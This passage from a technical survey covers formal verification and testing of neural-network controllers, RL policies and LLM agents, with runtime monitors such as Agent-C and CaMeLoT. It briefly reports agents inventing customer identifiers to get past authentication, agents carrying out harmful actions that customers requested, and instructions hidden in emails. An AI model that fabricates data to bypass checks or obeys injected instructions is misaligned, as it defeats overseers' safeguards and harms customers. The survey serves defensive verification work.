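where d is the distance in metres and v the speed in m/s. While the car brakes, v²/10 falls exactly as fast as d, so B stays constant. While it drives on at 20 m/s, B rises by 2 between two decisions a tenth of a second apart. At that speed, the network therefore has to brake whenever B is above −2. This turns a question about whole runs into a question about single passes through the network, for all states near the boundary. The difficulty is finding B. Here it comes from the formula for stopping distance, but for more complicated systems there may be no obvious candidate, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

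### What current tools can prove

An annual competition compares tools for loops with neural-network controllers. For 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several versions:

| Tool | Versions reported | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
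| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A refutation means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement. One of immrax's two refutations is doubtful because the accompanying text describes it as a proof.

The easiest benchmark is a cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 neurons. The tools must prove that the distance to the car ahead stays safe for five seconds after that car suddenly brakes. All four did so in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. A small drone with 12 state variables was much harder to verify. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

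No tool fully solved either of two benchmarks. In one, a spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance. Simulated runs looked safe, but CORA's computed set of reachable states grew too large to prove it, and JuliaReach succeeded only with half the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. In the other, a network balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second check includes 500 decisions. CORA proved this benchmark after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent, leaving about 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

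Training can make a network easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to check a network trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to check one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Changing the training seems more promising than waiting for faster tools, because the set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or more than 12 inputs.

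### Exact probabilities for a trained policy

In a Markov decision process, the model leaves the choice of action open. A trained policy fixes that choice in every state, and what remains is a *Markov chain*, a model with only probabilistic steps. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build this chain by querying the policy. They start in the initial state, ask the network for the probability of each action, add every state that these actions can lead to, and continue from there until no new states appear. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

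P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s, a, s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action then leads to s′. If a policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a certain square with probability 0.2, it contributes 0.06.

The model checker Storm then computes the probability of failure from a system of equations. In each state, this probability is the average of the failure probabilities in the next states, weighted by how likely each state is. Suppose that at each step a robot waits with probability 0.1 and otherwise crosses a road, where a car hits it with probability 0.02. Its failure probability x satisfies x = 0.1x + 0.9 × 0.02, so x = 0.02. The equation covers runs with any number of waits.

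Gross and Spieker applied the method to simplified versions of games. They compared each trained policy, which picks its actions at random, with a version that always takes the most probable action:

| Property | Actions included | States | Transitions | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | most probable | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 s |
| | all | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 s |
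| Crazy Climber: ever collides | most probable | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 s |
| | all | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | most probable | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 s |
| | all | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects. The simplified policy never collides, but the trained policy eventually does with probability 1. The property has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad action adds up. If that chance were one in a thousand at each step, 63 per cent of runs would fail within 1,000 steps. Checking a simplified policy can therefore give a completely wrong answer about the original.

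In Freeway, the best possible policy crosses the road with probability 1.0, so the trained policy, at 0.7, is far from optimal. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses such optimal values to judge policies written by language models.

The number of states limits the method much more than the size of the network, which the method only queries. Nearly all the time went into building the chain, at about 31 states a second for the full Crazy Climber policy. At that rate, a million states would take nine hours and a billion about a year. The method also requires finitely many states and actions and a policy without memory. The policies for Freeway and Crazy Climber receive pictures, but each state has exactly one picture, whereas a real camera can record countless different pictures of the same situation.

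### Replacing the camera and the network with error rates

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and receives colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

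Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, remove both the camera and the network from the model. In their place they put a table of how often the network reports each position when the aircraft is really in another. They measured these rates on 11,108 labelled pictures. For the heading, divided into three ranges, they are:

| True range | Reported as 0 | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 |
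|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws a report from the row for the true heading, the controller reacts to the report, and the aircraft moves. The result is again a Markov chain, and a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. The size of the table does not depend on how many parameters the network has.

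The zero in the table means that none of the 2,101 pictures in range 1 produced a report of range 2. The model therefore gives this error a probability of zero, but by the rule for tests without a failure, the pictures show only that the probability is below about 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use the numbers of pictures to calculate a confidence interval for the final result.

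They also add a guard that checks each picture against rules extracted from the network. In the test data, 82.1 per cent of pictures pass. If a picture fails, the system takes another, and after too many failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. The model then uses error rates measured only on pictures that pass, on the hypothesis that the network is more accurate on these.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are a representative sample and that conditions do not change. The chain also requires a less visible assumption, that errors in successive pictures are independent once the true position is known. For the braking car, this can matter more than the error rate itself. Suppose the pedestrian network misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in single pictures, and that the car has three pictures left in which an obstacle report would still let it stop in time. If misses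 are independent, the probability of missing all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 per cent. If the network either recognises a particular pedestrian in every picture or in none, the probability is 5 per cent, which is 400 times higher. A table of error rates for single pictures is the same in both cases.

Real networks probably lie in between. Suppose 5 per cent of pedestrians are hard to see, and the network misses them in 80 per cent of pictures and the others in 1 per cent. The overall miss rate is still about 5 per cent, but the network misses about 2.6 per cent of pedestrians three times in a row. Engineers could add "hard to see" to the model as a state if they knew what made a pedestrian hard to see. They could also measure runs of misses on video. Without such evidence, they can justify only the 5 per cent figure.

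### Dividing the proof among components

Checking the loop as a single piece has the drawback that any change invalidates the whole result. *Assume-guarantee contracts* divide the work. A contract consists of an assumption A about what a component receives and a guarantee G about what it does, and the component satisfies the contract if G holds in every run where A holds. The braking car might have three contracts:

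- If a pedestrian is in view, the network reports an obstacle by the third picture.
- If the controller reads an obstacle report, it reaches brake within two steps.
- If the controller is in brake, the car slows down by at least 5 m/s².

At 15 m/s, the first two contracts allow a delay of half a second, in which the car travels 7.5 metres. It then needs another 22.5 metres to stop. Together, the contracts imply that the car stops within 30 metres of the point where the pedestrian came into view. The earlier model check proved the second contract, and a new network would affect only the first.

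The first contract will hold only with some probability. As in the transference theorem, failure probabilities add up, so if one contract holds in at least 99 per cent of runs and another in at least 99.9 per cent, both hold in at least 98.9 per cent.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates such arguments. The tool accepts simulated tests, proofs that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, and plain assumptions, and it records which of these each conclusion depends on. In one example, an emergency-braking system uses the median of three distance readings, which come from a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser sensor is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median must be accurate whatever the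 camera system reports, because the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them.

These conditions hold in 35 per cent of the simulated situations, so the tool can focus on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, Vin and colleagues could claim that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases, compared with 91.55 per cent when they tested the system as a whole. For a drone flying along a wall, the proof covered 53 per cent of situations, and the lower bound rose from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent.

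For the drone, the bound on the failure rate fell from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, which is about what one would expect. Skipping 53 per cent of situations lets the same budget cover about 2.1 times as many, and this should roughly halve the bound if no simulation fails. The gain for the car is harder to explain. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes with their method gave a better bound than eight hours of ordinary testing, but skipping 35 per cent of situations lets the same budget cover only about 1.5 times as many.

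The guarantee also depends on the manufacturers being right and on the pieces of evidence being independent. Two sets of tests in the same simulator may share its mistakes. The car example also contains no neural network, since its camera system is just the true distance plus a little random noise. The method for combining evidence is still useful, and writing the proofs, its most laborious part, may be getting easier. The proofs for the car took a long time to write by hand, while an AI coding tool wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote it.

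### Searching for a violation when proof fails

If a control loop is too complicated for a proof, engineers can look for a run that breaks the requirement. *Falsification* guides this search with the robustness score of signal temporal logic, which measures how close a run came to failing. The tool simulates a run, calculates the score, changes the inputs and tries again, favouring changes that lower the score. Many tools occasionally accept a change that raises the score, so that the search does not get stuck in a local minimum.

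The competition tools use a simpler version before attempting a proof. CORA simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with reachable sets, because rounding errors could have made a safe run look unsafe.

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried the falsification tool S-TaLiRo on three industrial models: a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. Each came with a conventional controller and a learned one, and together they had eight requirements. For each requirement, the tool made 30 attempts with up to 300 iterations each. It found violations of seven requirements with the conventional controllers, in an average of 26 attempts out of 30. With the learned controllers it found violations of five, in an average of 18 attempts. (The paper's results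 for a second experiment give eight and six requirements instead.)

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that falsification is less effective for learned controllers. That may be true, but the learned controllers may also have fewer faults. When the tool finds no violation, we cannot tell whether the requirement always holds or the tool missed a violation. The condenser is better evidence because all its controllers violate the requirement to keep the pressure within a narrow band for five seconds. On average, the tool took 0.2 seconds with the conventional controller and 74 seconds with the learned ones. Some of the difference may still come from slower simulation or rarer violations.

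A search that finds no failure does not support any particular bound on the failure rate. The tool chooses inputs to cause failures, so they do not follow the operational profile, and the statistical formulas for random tests do not apply.

### How far to trust the environment model

All these results apply to a model of the system, and small differences between models can reverse them. In one competition benchmark, a network has to bring a pendulum close to upright. Three tools modeled the network as acting every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a network that acts continuously, and it found a violation.

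Another benchmark is a system that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice. Tools that could not handle every choice assumed either that the pilot always picks the middle one or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the system is safe under the first assumption but unsafe under the second, so a proof that assumes the middle choice is little evidence that the system is safe with real pilots.

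Engineers can use (ε, δ)-conformance to test how closely a model matches the real system. In a probabilistic model, a range such as 3 to 8 per cent can replace a single miss rate of 5 per cent. The probability of three independent misses in a row then lies between 0.0027 and 0.051 per cent. Storm can check such *interval models*, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

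Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn the probability ranges from simulated runs and use conformance tests to find where the model needs more data. The learned model runs alongside the system and estimates the risk of an accident in the next few steps, using the highest risk that any probabilities within the ranges would produce. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, this estimate is never lower than an ideal monitor's. But Skurka and colleagues take the list of states and possible transitions as given, for instance from physics, and wider ranges do not help if the list is missing an event.

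*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a planner that chooses actions using a program, written by a language model, that predicts how a small world behaves. The program passes its acceptance test if it reproduces N sampled runs. If a rare event occurs in a share r of such runs, all N miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. A program that gets the event wrong can therefore pass, just as a faulty system can pass every random test.

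In one of these worlds, a cart moves along a track with a wall, and the sampled runs use random actions. When the wall is in its most distant position, only 0.24 per cent of runs touch it. A sample of 100 runs therefore has a 79 per cent chance of including none that touch the wall, and reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 1,250 runs. A program that omits the wall passes the test perfectly whenever no sampled run touches the wall, however strict the comparison.

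The planner makes the omission much more harmful. A large reward lies beyond the wall, and in the faulty program the cart can drive straight to it. The planner therefore steered the cart into the wall in every episode, and the cart stayed stuck there. The same event had occurred in only one random run in 400. The planner searches for the best outcome, and the program's error made the route through the wall look best. A policy trained in a faulty simulator could fail in the same way.

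A proof about an incomplete model has the same weakness as a statistical claim based on an incomplete operational profile. If an event that the model omits occurs in one real drive in 10,000, the proof cannot support a failure rate below 10^-4, however low the rate in the model. Engineers can estimate how often such events occur by recording real drives, but the frequency depends on how the car drives, as the cart's collisions with the wall show. They therefore need to record drives with the controller they want to verify, and record new ones after retraining it.

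## Verifying agents built on language models

Many language models now work as *agents*, in which an ordinary program connects the model to tools such as a customer database or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which has a name and a list of arguments, and the program can inspect both before carrying it out. An agent's actions can therefore have a formal specification, even if the text it writes cannot. Sifakis considers rigorous testing of language models almost impossible, and he has a good case where text is concerned, since nobody can define in general which answers are correct or try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs.

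In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies related to specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents built on language models. They consider checking agents while they run the most mature approach, but rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain, mostly because each claim rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

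### A refund agent that may write anything

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. At each step the language model can send the customer a message, ask an identity service to check the customer, order the payment, or refuse the refund. If the program cannot read an output as a tool call, it treats the output as a message. The program also records whether the identity check has succeeded, and blocks payment until the check succeeds. The shop requires that the agent never pay before a successful check, and that every request eventually end in a payment or a refusal.

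To check this, engineers model the program exactly and replace the language model with an arbitrary choice among the four actions. The identity service may also give either answer. The resulting model has four states, and a request ends once it reaches "paid" or "refused":

| Current state | Message | Identity check | Payment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unverified | unverified | verified or unverified | unverified (call blocked) | refused |
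| verified | verified | verified | paid | refused |

Every possible output falls into one of the four columns. Only one entry leads to "paid", and it is in the row for "verified", a state the agent can reach only through a successful check. The first requirement therefore holds whatever the language model writes, even if a customer has tricked it. It also still holds if the provider updates the model.

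The second requirement fails. The model checker returns a loop in which the language model sends messages forever. A real language model may never do this, but an arbitrary chooser can. Engineers could add a *fairness* assumption, which here means that the agent eventually chooses any action that stays available. The requirement would then hold, but the assumption is hard to justify for a language model. It would be safer for the program to pass the request to an employee after 20 steps. Every request then ends in a payment, a refusal or a handover, whatever the model writes. But an agent that hands every request to an employee would also satisfy this weaker requirement.

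The two requirements illustrate a general distinction between prohibitions, which researchers call *safety properties*, and promises of progress, which they call *liveness properties*. If an agent breaks a prohibition, there is a first forbidden action, and a program that monitors every action can block it. A broken promise of progress has no such moment, because after any number of messages the next step might still resolve the request. Statements about what is possible in the table also do not carry over to the agent. Every open request in the table can still reach a refusal, but this only means that the program permits one.

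Requirements about meaning are harder still to verify. "Verified" means that the identity service reported a success, which a thief with the right documents may also get. If the shop refunds only damaged goods, the program can check that the record contains the entry "damage confirmed". But if the language model writes that entry after reading the customer's description, whether the shop meets the requirement again depends on the language model.

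Even a prohibition needs two further conditions. First, the program must control every route to the payment service, and it does not if the agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer that stores the shop's passwords. Second, the formula must cover everything the shop cares about. In the example, the first requirement would still hold if a customer passed the identity check under her own name and then asked for a refund on someone else's order.

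Dantas and colleagues describe two such systems. AgentVerify places the language model inside a finite state machine as a source of arbitrary choices. AgentProof checks the graph of steps that developers lay out for an agent, and takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 such graphs, 55 per cent broke a rule about human approval.

### Blocking forbidden calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the language model is generating it. One of its rules closes the gap in the refund example by letting the agent look up an order only after it has found the customer by email address, and only if that customer owns the order.

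Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and their results. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record and uses a *solver*, a program that looks for ways to satisfy logical formulas, to check whether the record can still continue without breaking any rule. If not, the model has to propose something else.

This test treats required actions differently from forbidden ones. Suppose an agent that opens a file must later close it. While the session continues, the agent could still close the file, so Agent-C blocks nothing under this rule. If the language model ends the session with the file open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends without an error mark obeyed the rules, but not that every session ends without one.

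Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. The table gives results for the 115 retail tasks. DynaGuard uses a language model as a judge, while AgentSpec checks rules with a program.

| Agent | Tasks without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
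| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

The 100 per cent is expected, because Agent-C enforces the rules that define a violation. The second column is more informative. If Agent-C had often blocked harmless calls, the share of completed tasks would probably have fallen, but it rose. The share was not always higher than with other tools. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 35.8 per cent with Agent-C and 38.7 per cent with AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29 per cent of these, but with Agent-C it never did. The checks increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

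Some rules require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records consent. The language model apparently decides when to call this tool, so the solver can check that the record contains a confirmation but not that the customer gave one.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) got much worse results on the same benchmark in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 episodes, some with a verifier that could reject each proposed action. In most settings, the agents with a verifier completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without a violation. After a rejection, GPT-OSS-20B still completed up to 21 per cent of the simpler tasks but almost none of the complex retail tasks. Models often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication step. The extra steps also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

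Dantas and colleagues take this as evidence that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself lead to safe, completed tasks. That is true in general, since a blocked agent may get stuck. But the experiment is weak evidence against formal checks, because its verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, and after three attempts the program carried out the last proposal anyway. The survey also repeats the claim that the verifier blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. Sah and colleagues make this claim in their abstract, but elsewhere they use the 94 per cent figure for a different quantity, the share of episodes in which the verifier intercepted such actions.

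Testers can also check the record after an agent has finished. This is too late to prevent harm, but testers can then decide whether a promise of progress was kept, because the agent will take no further steps. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores finished records with temporal logic. In one of its examples, two runs give the same answer but only one searches the files first, which a test of the answer alone would miss. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies offline checks on two agent benchmarks, using a temporal logic that can also express time limits.

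### Checking a complete plan

It is easier to prove that an agent will make progress if its language model has to commit to a plan. In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, one language model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second language model, which cannot call tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts the values the plan needs. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change a value but not the steps of the plan.

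Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a model checker that examines the plan before any tool runs. One of their examples is an agent that handles security alerts and must resolve or escalate every ticket it creates:

AG (create ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate))

AF means that something eventually happens on every path. If a plan creates a ticket and then stops, the model checker returns this path as a counterexample, and the language model tries to repair the plan. The property can hold here because the language model no longer chooses freely at every step. However, the property concerns only the calls, so a plan that calls "resolve" satisfies the formula even if the computer remains infected.

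Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them, so the test confirms that CaMeLoT works but is not a fair comparison of the two.

A test on 97 ordinary tasks gives a better idea of the cost. None of the tasks contained an attack. In 22 cases, the plan did not do what the user wanted. The remaining 75 were:

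| | CaMeL allows | CaMeL blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT allows | 42 | 9 |
| CaMeLoT blocks | 7 | 17 |

CaMeLoT blocked 24 plans although nobody was attacking the agent. It checks plans before they run, when it is still unclear, for example, who wrote the description of a calendar event, so it treats the description as untrusted. Six of the seven plans that only CaMeLoT blocked were office tasks, where this uncertainty is common. A plan has to pass both CaMeL and CaMeLoT, which reduces the number of completed tasks from 49 to 42. Automatic repair, which was almost entirely switched off in this test, might recover some of the lost tasks.

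CaMeLoT also simplifies the plan by replacing every "if" condition with a free choice and letting every loop repeat any number of times. Like other abstractions, this can cause false alarms. If a plan resolves the ticket only after a loop, the simplified loop might never end, although the real one works through a finite list. A fairness assumption would remove this alarm. Statements about possibility can instead pass wrongly, because the model checker may report that a plan can reach a call whose real condition is never true.

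### Estimating probabilities from logs

If engineers have logs of many conversations, they can replace the arbitrary choices with estimated probabilities. They group the situations in the logs into states, count how often each state leads to another, and use the relative frequencies as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. A model checker can then calculate, for instance, how likely a request is to still be open after 20 steps.

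*ProbGuard* (2025) does this for self-driving cars and household agents. It describes each situation by yes-or-no facts, learns a Markov chain over them, and uses the chain during operation to predict violations. Each prediction takes less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for cars. Dantas and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe behaviour in household agents by 65 per cent, while the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of tasks. In driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without a false alarm.

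Like the taxiway model, the calculation assumes that earlier steps do not matter once the current state is known. This is doubtful for a language model, which can read the whole conversation before every step. Suppose the refund agent's logs contain 100 resolved conversations with 380 steps in total. A Markov chain with a single state for open requests gives each step a 100 in 380 chance of resolving the request, or about 26 per cent. The probability that a request is still open after 20 steps is then

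(1 − 100/380)^20 ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 per cent, comfortably below a limit of, say, 1 per cent.

But suppose that 90 of the requests were simple, with a 50 per cent chance of being resolved at each step, and the other 10 were complicated, with a chance of only 5 per cent. On average, these requests would take 90 × 2 + 10 × 20 = 380 steps, the same total as in the logs. The true share still open after 20 steps would be 3.6 per cent, 16 times the estimate. The shop could discover this mistake by counting the long conversations in its logs. It could not do so for an event too rare to appear there, and rare events are the main reason to calculate a probability instead of counting.

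A separate state for complicated requests would correct the estimate, but more states require more data. Twenty yes-or-no facts can produce about a million states. A thousand conversations of 50 steps visit at most 50,000 of them, or 5 per cent, and provide no estimates for the rest. *ProbGuard* analyses how far the learned probabilities may differ from the true ones when data are limited. Such an analysis accounts for errors caused by too few logs, but not for errors caused by states that leave out something important.

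The probabilities may also change after engineers measure them. A new version of the language model may ask more questions before it decides, or customers may learn which stories lead to a refund. The result, like certificates over prompt distributions, covers only conversations similar to those in the sample. Engineers can check the probabilities against recent logs and estimate them again, but a sudden change can cause harm before there are new logs to check.

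### Translating rules into logic

Companies write their rules in ordinary language, and someone has to turn them into formulas. A mistake at this stage is hard to notice, because the checker correctly enforces the formula it is given, even if that formula misstates the rule.

A retail rule in τ-bench allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C's formula for this rule accepts a payment method if it matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the formula does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the payment tool itself rejects the card, the agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and still score 100 per cent for following the rules.

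Language models can do the translation, and according to Dantas and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of the temporal-logic formulas the models write are grammatically well formed. The formulas are much less certain to have the right meaning. The survey's main figure comes from the Planetarium benchmark, on which GPT-4o produced valid output in 96.1 per cent of cases but correct output in only 24.8 per cent. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. These numbers need some caution, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the benchmark uses PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, instead of temporal logic. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues say only that no study has shown an error rate below 10 per cent across open-ended tasks.

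Nikolaou and colleagues measured something closer to what an agent needs. Their language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chooses from ten templates, such as "b only after a", and fills in the names of tools. An ordinary program then writes the formula. For 85 of 97 user requests, the formula required exactly the right set of actions, an error rate of 12.4 per cent. This measure ignores the order of the actions and their arguments, so the true error rate may be higher.

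The templates guarantee well-formed formulas. When Nikolaou and colleagues let models write temporal logic directly, 493 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 494 formulas were usable, but only 182 of 655 were usable from the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano, many of whose formulas referred to tools or facts that did not exist. For a strong model, the remaining problem is therefore almost entirely whether the formulas mean what was intended.

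The formula omits some of the request's meaning. In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if any seem suspicious. The extracted formula requires that changing the password remain possible after the agent fetches the transactions. A plan that changes the password because of an ordinary grocery bill satisfies this requirement, since "suspicious" does not appear in the formula.

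Kamath and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the retail rules for Agent-C. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same results as handwritten ones, with no violations and 42.1 per cent of tasks completed. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only tasks with honest customers. A missing condition, such as a check of who owns the gift card, would matter most with dishonest ones.

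People who cannot read temporal logic can still test a translation by writing a few records of permitted and forbidden behaviour and checking that the formula accepts the permitted ones and rejects the forbidden ones. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for 20 rules, with one correct and one faulty plan for each, and the extracted formulas classified every plan correctly. But one pair per rule is very few. For the gift-card rule, a refund to an unrelated bank account would not reveal the mistake, because the formula correctly rejects it. The tester would have to think of a refund to somebody else's gift card.

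## Proposals for a testing theory of learned systems

Testers of learned components have many techniques but no general theory of what a passed test suite proves. Some researchers redefine what makes a test set good, while others would change the systems so that the old hypotheses become true. The most ambitious programme would prove safety relative to a mathematical model of the world.

### Scoring the tests as well as the system

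Sifakis's 2023 framework defines two functions for testing a property P, such as "the network reports an obstacle whenever the picture contains a pedestrian". The *efficiency function* eff(T) measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the behaviour relevant to P a test set T explores. The *score function* sc(T, R) measures how likely the system is to satisfy P, given the test results R. For ordinary software, the efficiency might be the share of branches the tests execute, and the score might be the share of tests that pass.

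Sifakis sets three minimal requirements:

- Monotonicity: adding tests never lowers the efficiency, so T₁ ⊆ T₂ implies eff(T₁) ≤ eff(T₂).
- Consistency: if P does not distinguish two test cases, they are equally efficient.
- Reproducibility: if eff(T₁) = eff(T₂), then sc(T₁, R₁) and sc(T₂, R₂) are close.

Without reproducibility, the score would depend on which tests the tester happened to pick. Adversarial examples cause this problem. Suppose the network detects a pedestrian in one picture but outputs "clear" for a copy with a few altered pixels. A human judge sees the same pedestrian in both, so by consistency the two pictures are equally efficient tests. But a test set containing only the original scores 1, while one containing only the altered copy scores 0.

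The argument depends on what "does not distinguish" means. Under Sifakis's formal definition, two test cases are equivalent if the system gets the same verdict on both, so the two pictures are not equivalent and there is no contradiction. However, a tester would have to run both tests to find out whether they are equivalent, so the definition is useless for choosing tests. The contradiction appears if "equivalent" means that the judge expects the same answer for both pictures, which is the only kind of equivalence testers can normally use.

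Sifakis suggests relaxing reproducibility if someone can find statistical criteria for what causes adversarial examples. Random sampling already partly provides this weaker reproducibility. If a network fails on 1 per cent of pictures, two random sets of 10,000 will usually give failure rates within about 0.3 percentage points of each other. But a set of 10,000 adversarial pictures would give a completely different rate. Reproducibility therefore depends on how the tester drew the set, which a function of the set alone cannot express.

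One of the framework's optional requirements is too strong. Under it, if T₁ and T₂ are equally efficient, and so are T₃ and T₄, then T₁ ∪ T₃ and T₂ ∪ T₄ must be too. Setting T₃ = T₄ = T₁ makes T₁ as efficient as T₁ ∪ T₂, so combining two equally efficient test sets would never help. Branch coverage violates this requirement, since two tests that each cover a different half of the branches together cover all of them.

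Sifakis compares how well test methods work for six kinds of system:

| System | Property | Choice of tests | Judge | Evidence from passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | based on a mathematical model | measurements | conclusive |
| Flight controller | safety properties | based on a mathematical model | automatic analysis | conclusive |
| Human population | response to a vaccine | statistical trial design | experts with a fixed method | statistical |
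| Image classifier | correct label, cat or dog | open question | person with clear criteria | perhaps statistical |
| Simulated self-driving system | formal rules, such as traffic rules | open question | automatic analysis | perhaps statistical |
| ChatGPT | suitable answers to questions | open question | person with subjective criteria | none that is objective |

"Conclusive" is too strong a word. Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's theory by 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers noticed only after the theory had passed many other tests. The vaccine is a more useful comparison for learned systems. Nobody has a complete model of the human body, but vaccine trials provide good evidence because statisticians know how to sample a population. For pictures and driving, there is a usable way to judge results but no comparable sampling method, and for ChatGPT there is neither.

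The framework therefore defines what an efficiency function must do but does not supply one for images or language. Li and colleagues later came closer to supplying one for driving. They can calculate the share of safely passable merging and crossing cases that a test set covers. But the calculation is valid only for rational and determinate autopilots, which most of the eight they tested were not.

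Sifakis also considers examining language models as society examines people. An examiner who watches someone merge safely on one road assumes that the person can merge on another. Long experience supports this uniformity hypothesis for people, but Sifakis doubts that it holds for neural networks, because slight changes to a question can change their answers.

### How many tests rule out every wrong system

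Budd and Angluin's view of testing as inference leads to another definition of a good test set, in which every wrong program in the class under consideration fails at least one test. Such a set is a complete test suite, with the class as its fault domain. Rahman and Eisty describe how Romanik and Vitter relaxed this goal in 1996 by asking how many tests it takes to establish that a program is *nearly* correct. Their limits on this number depend on the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, of the class.

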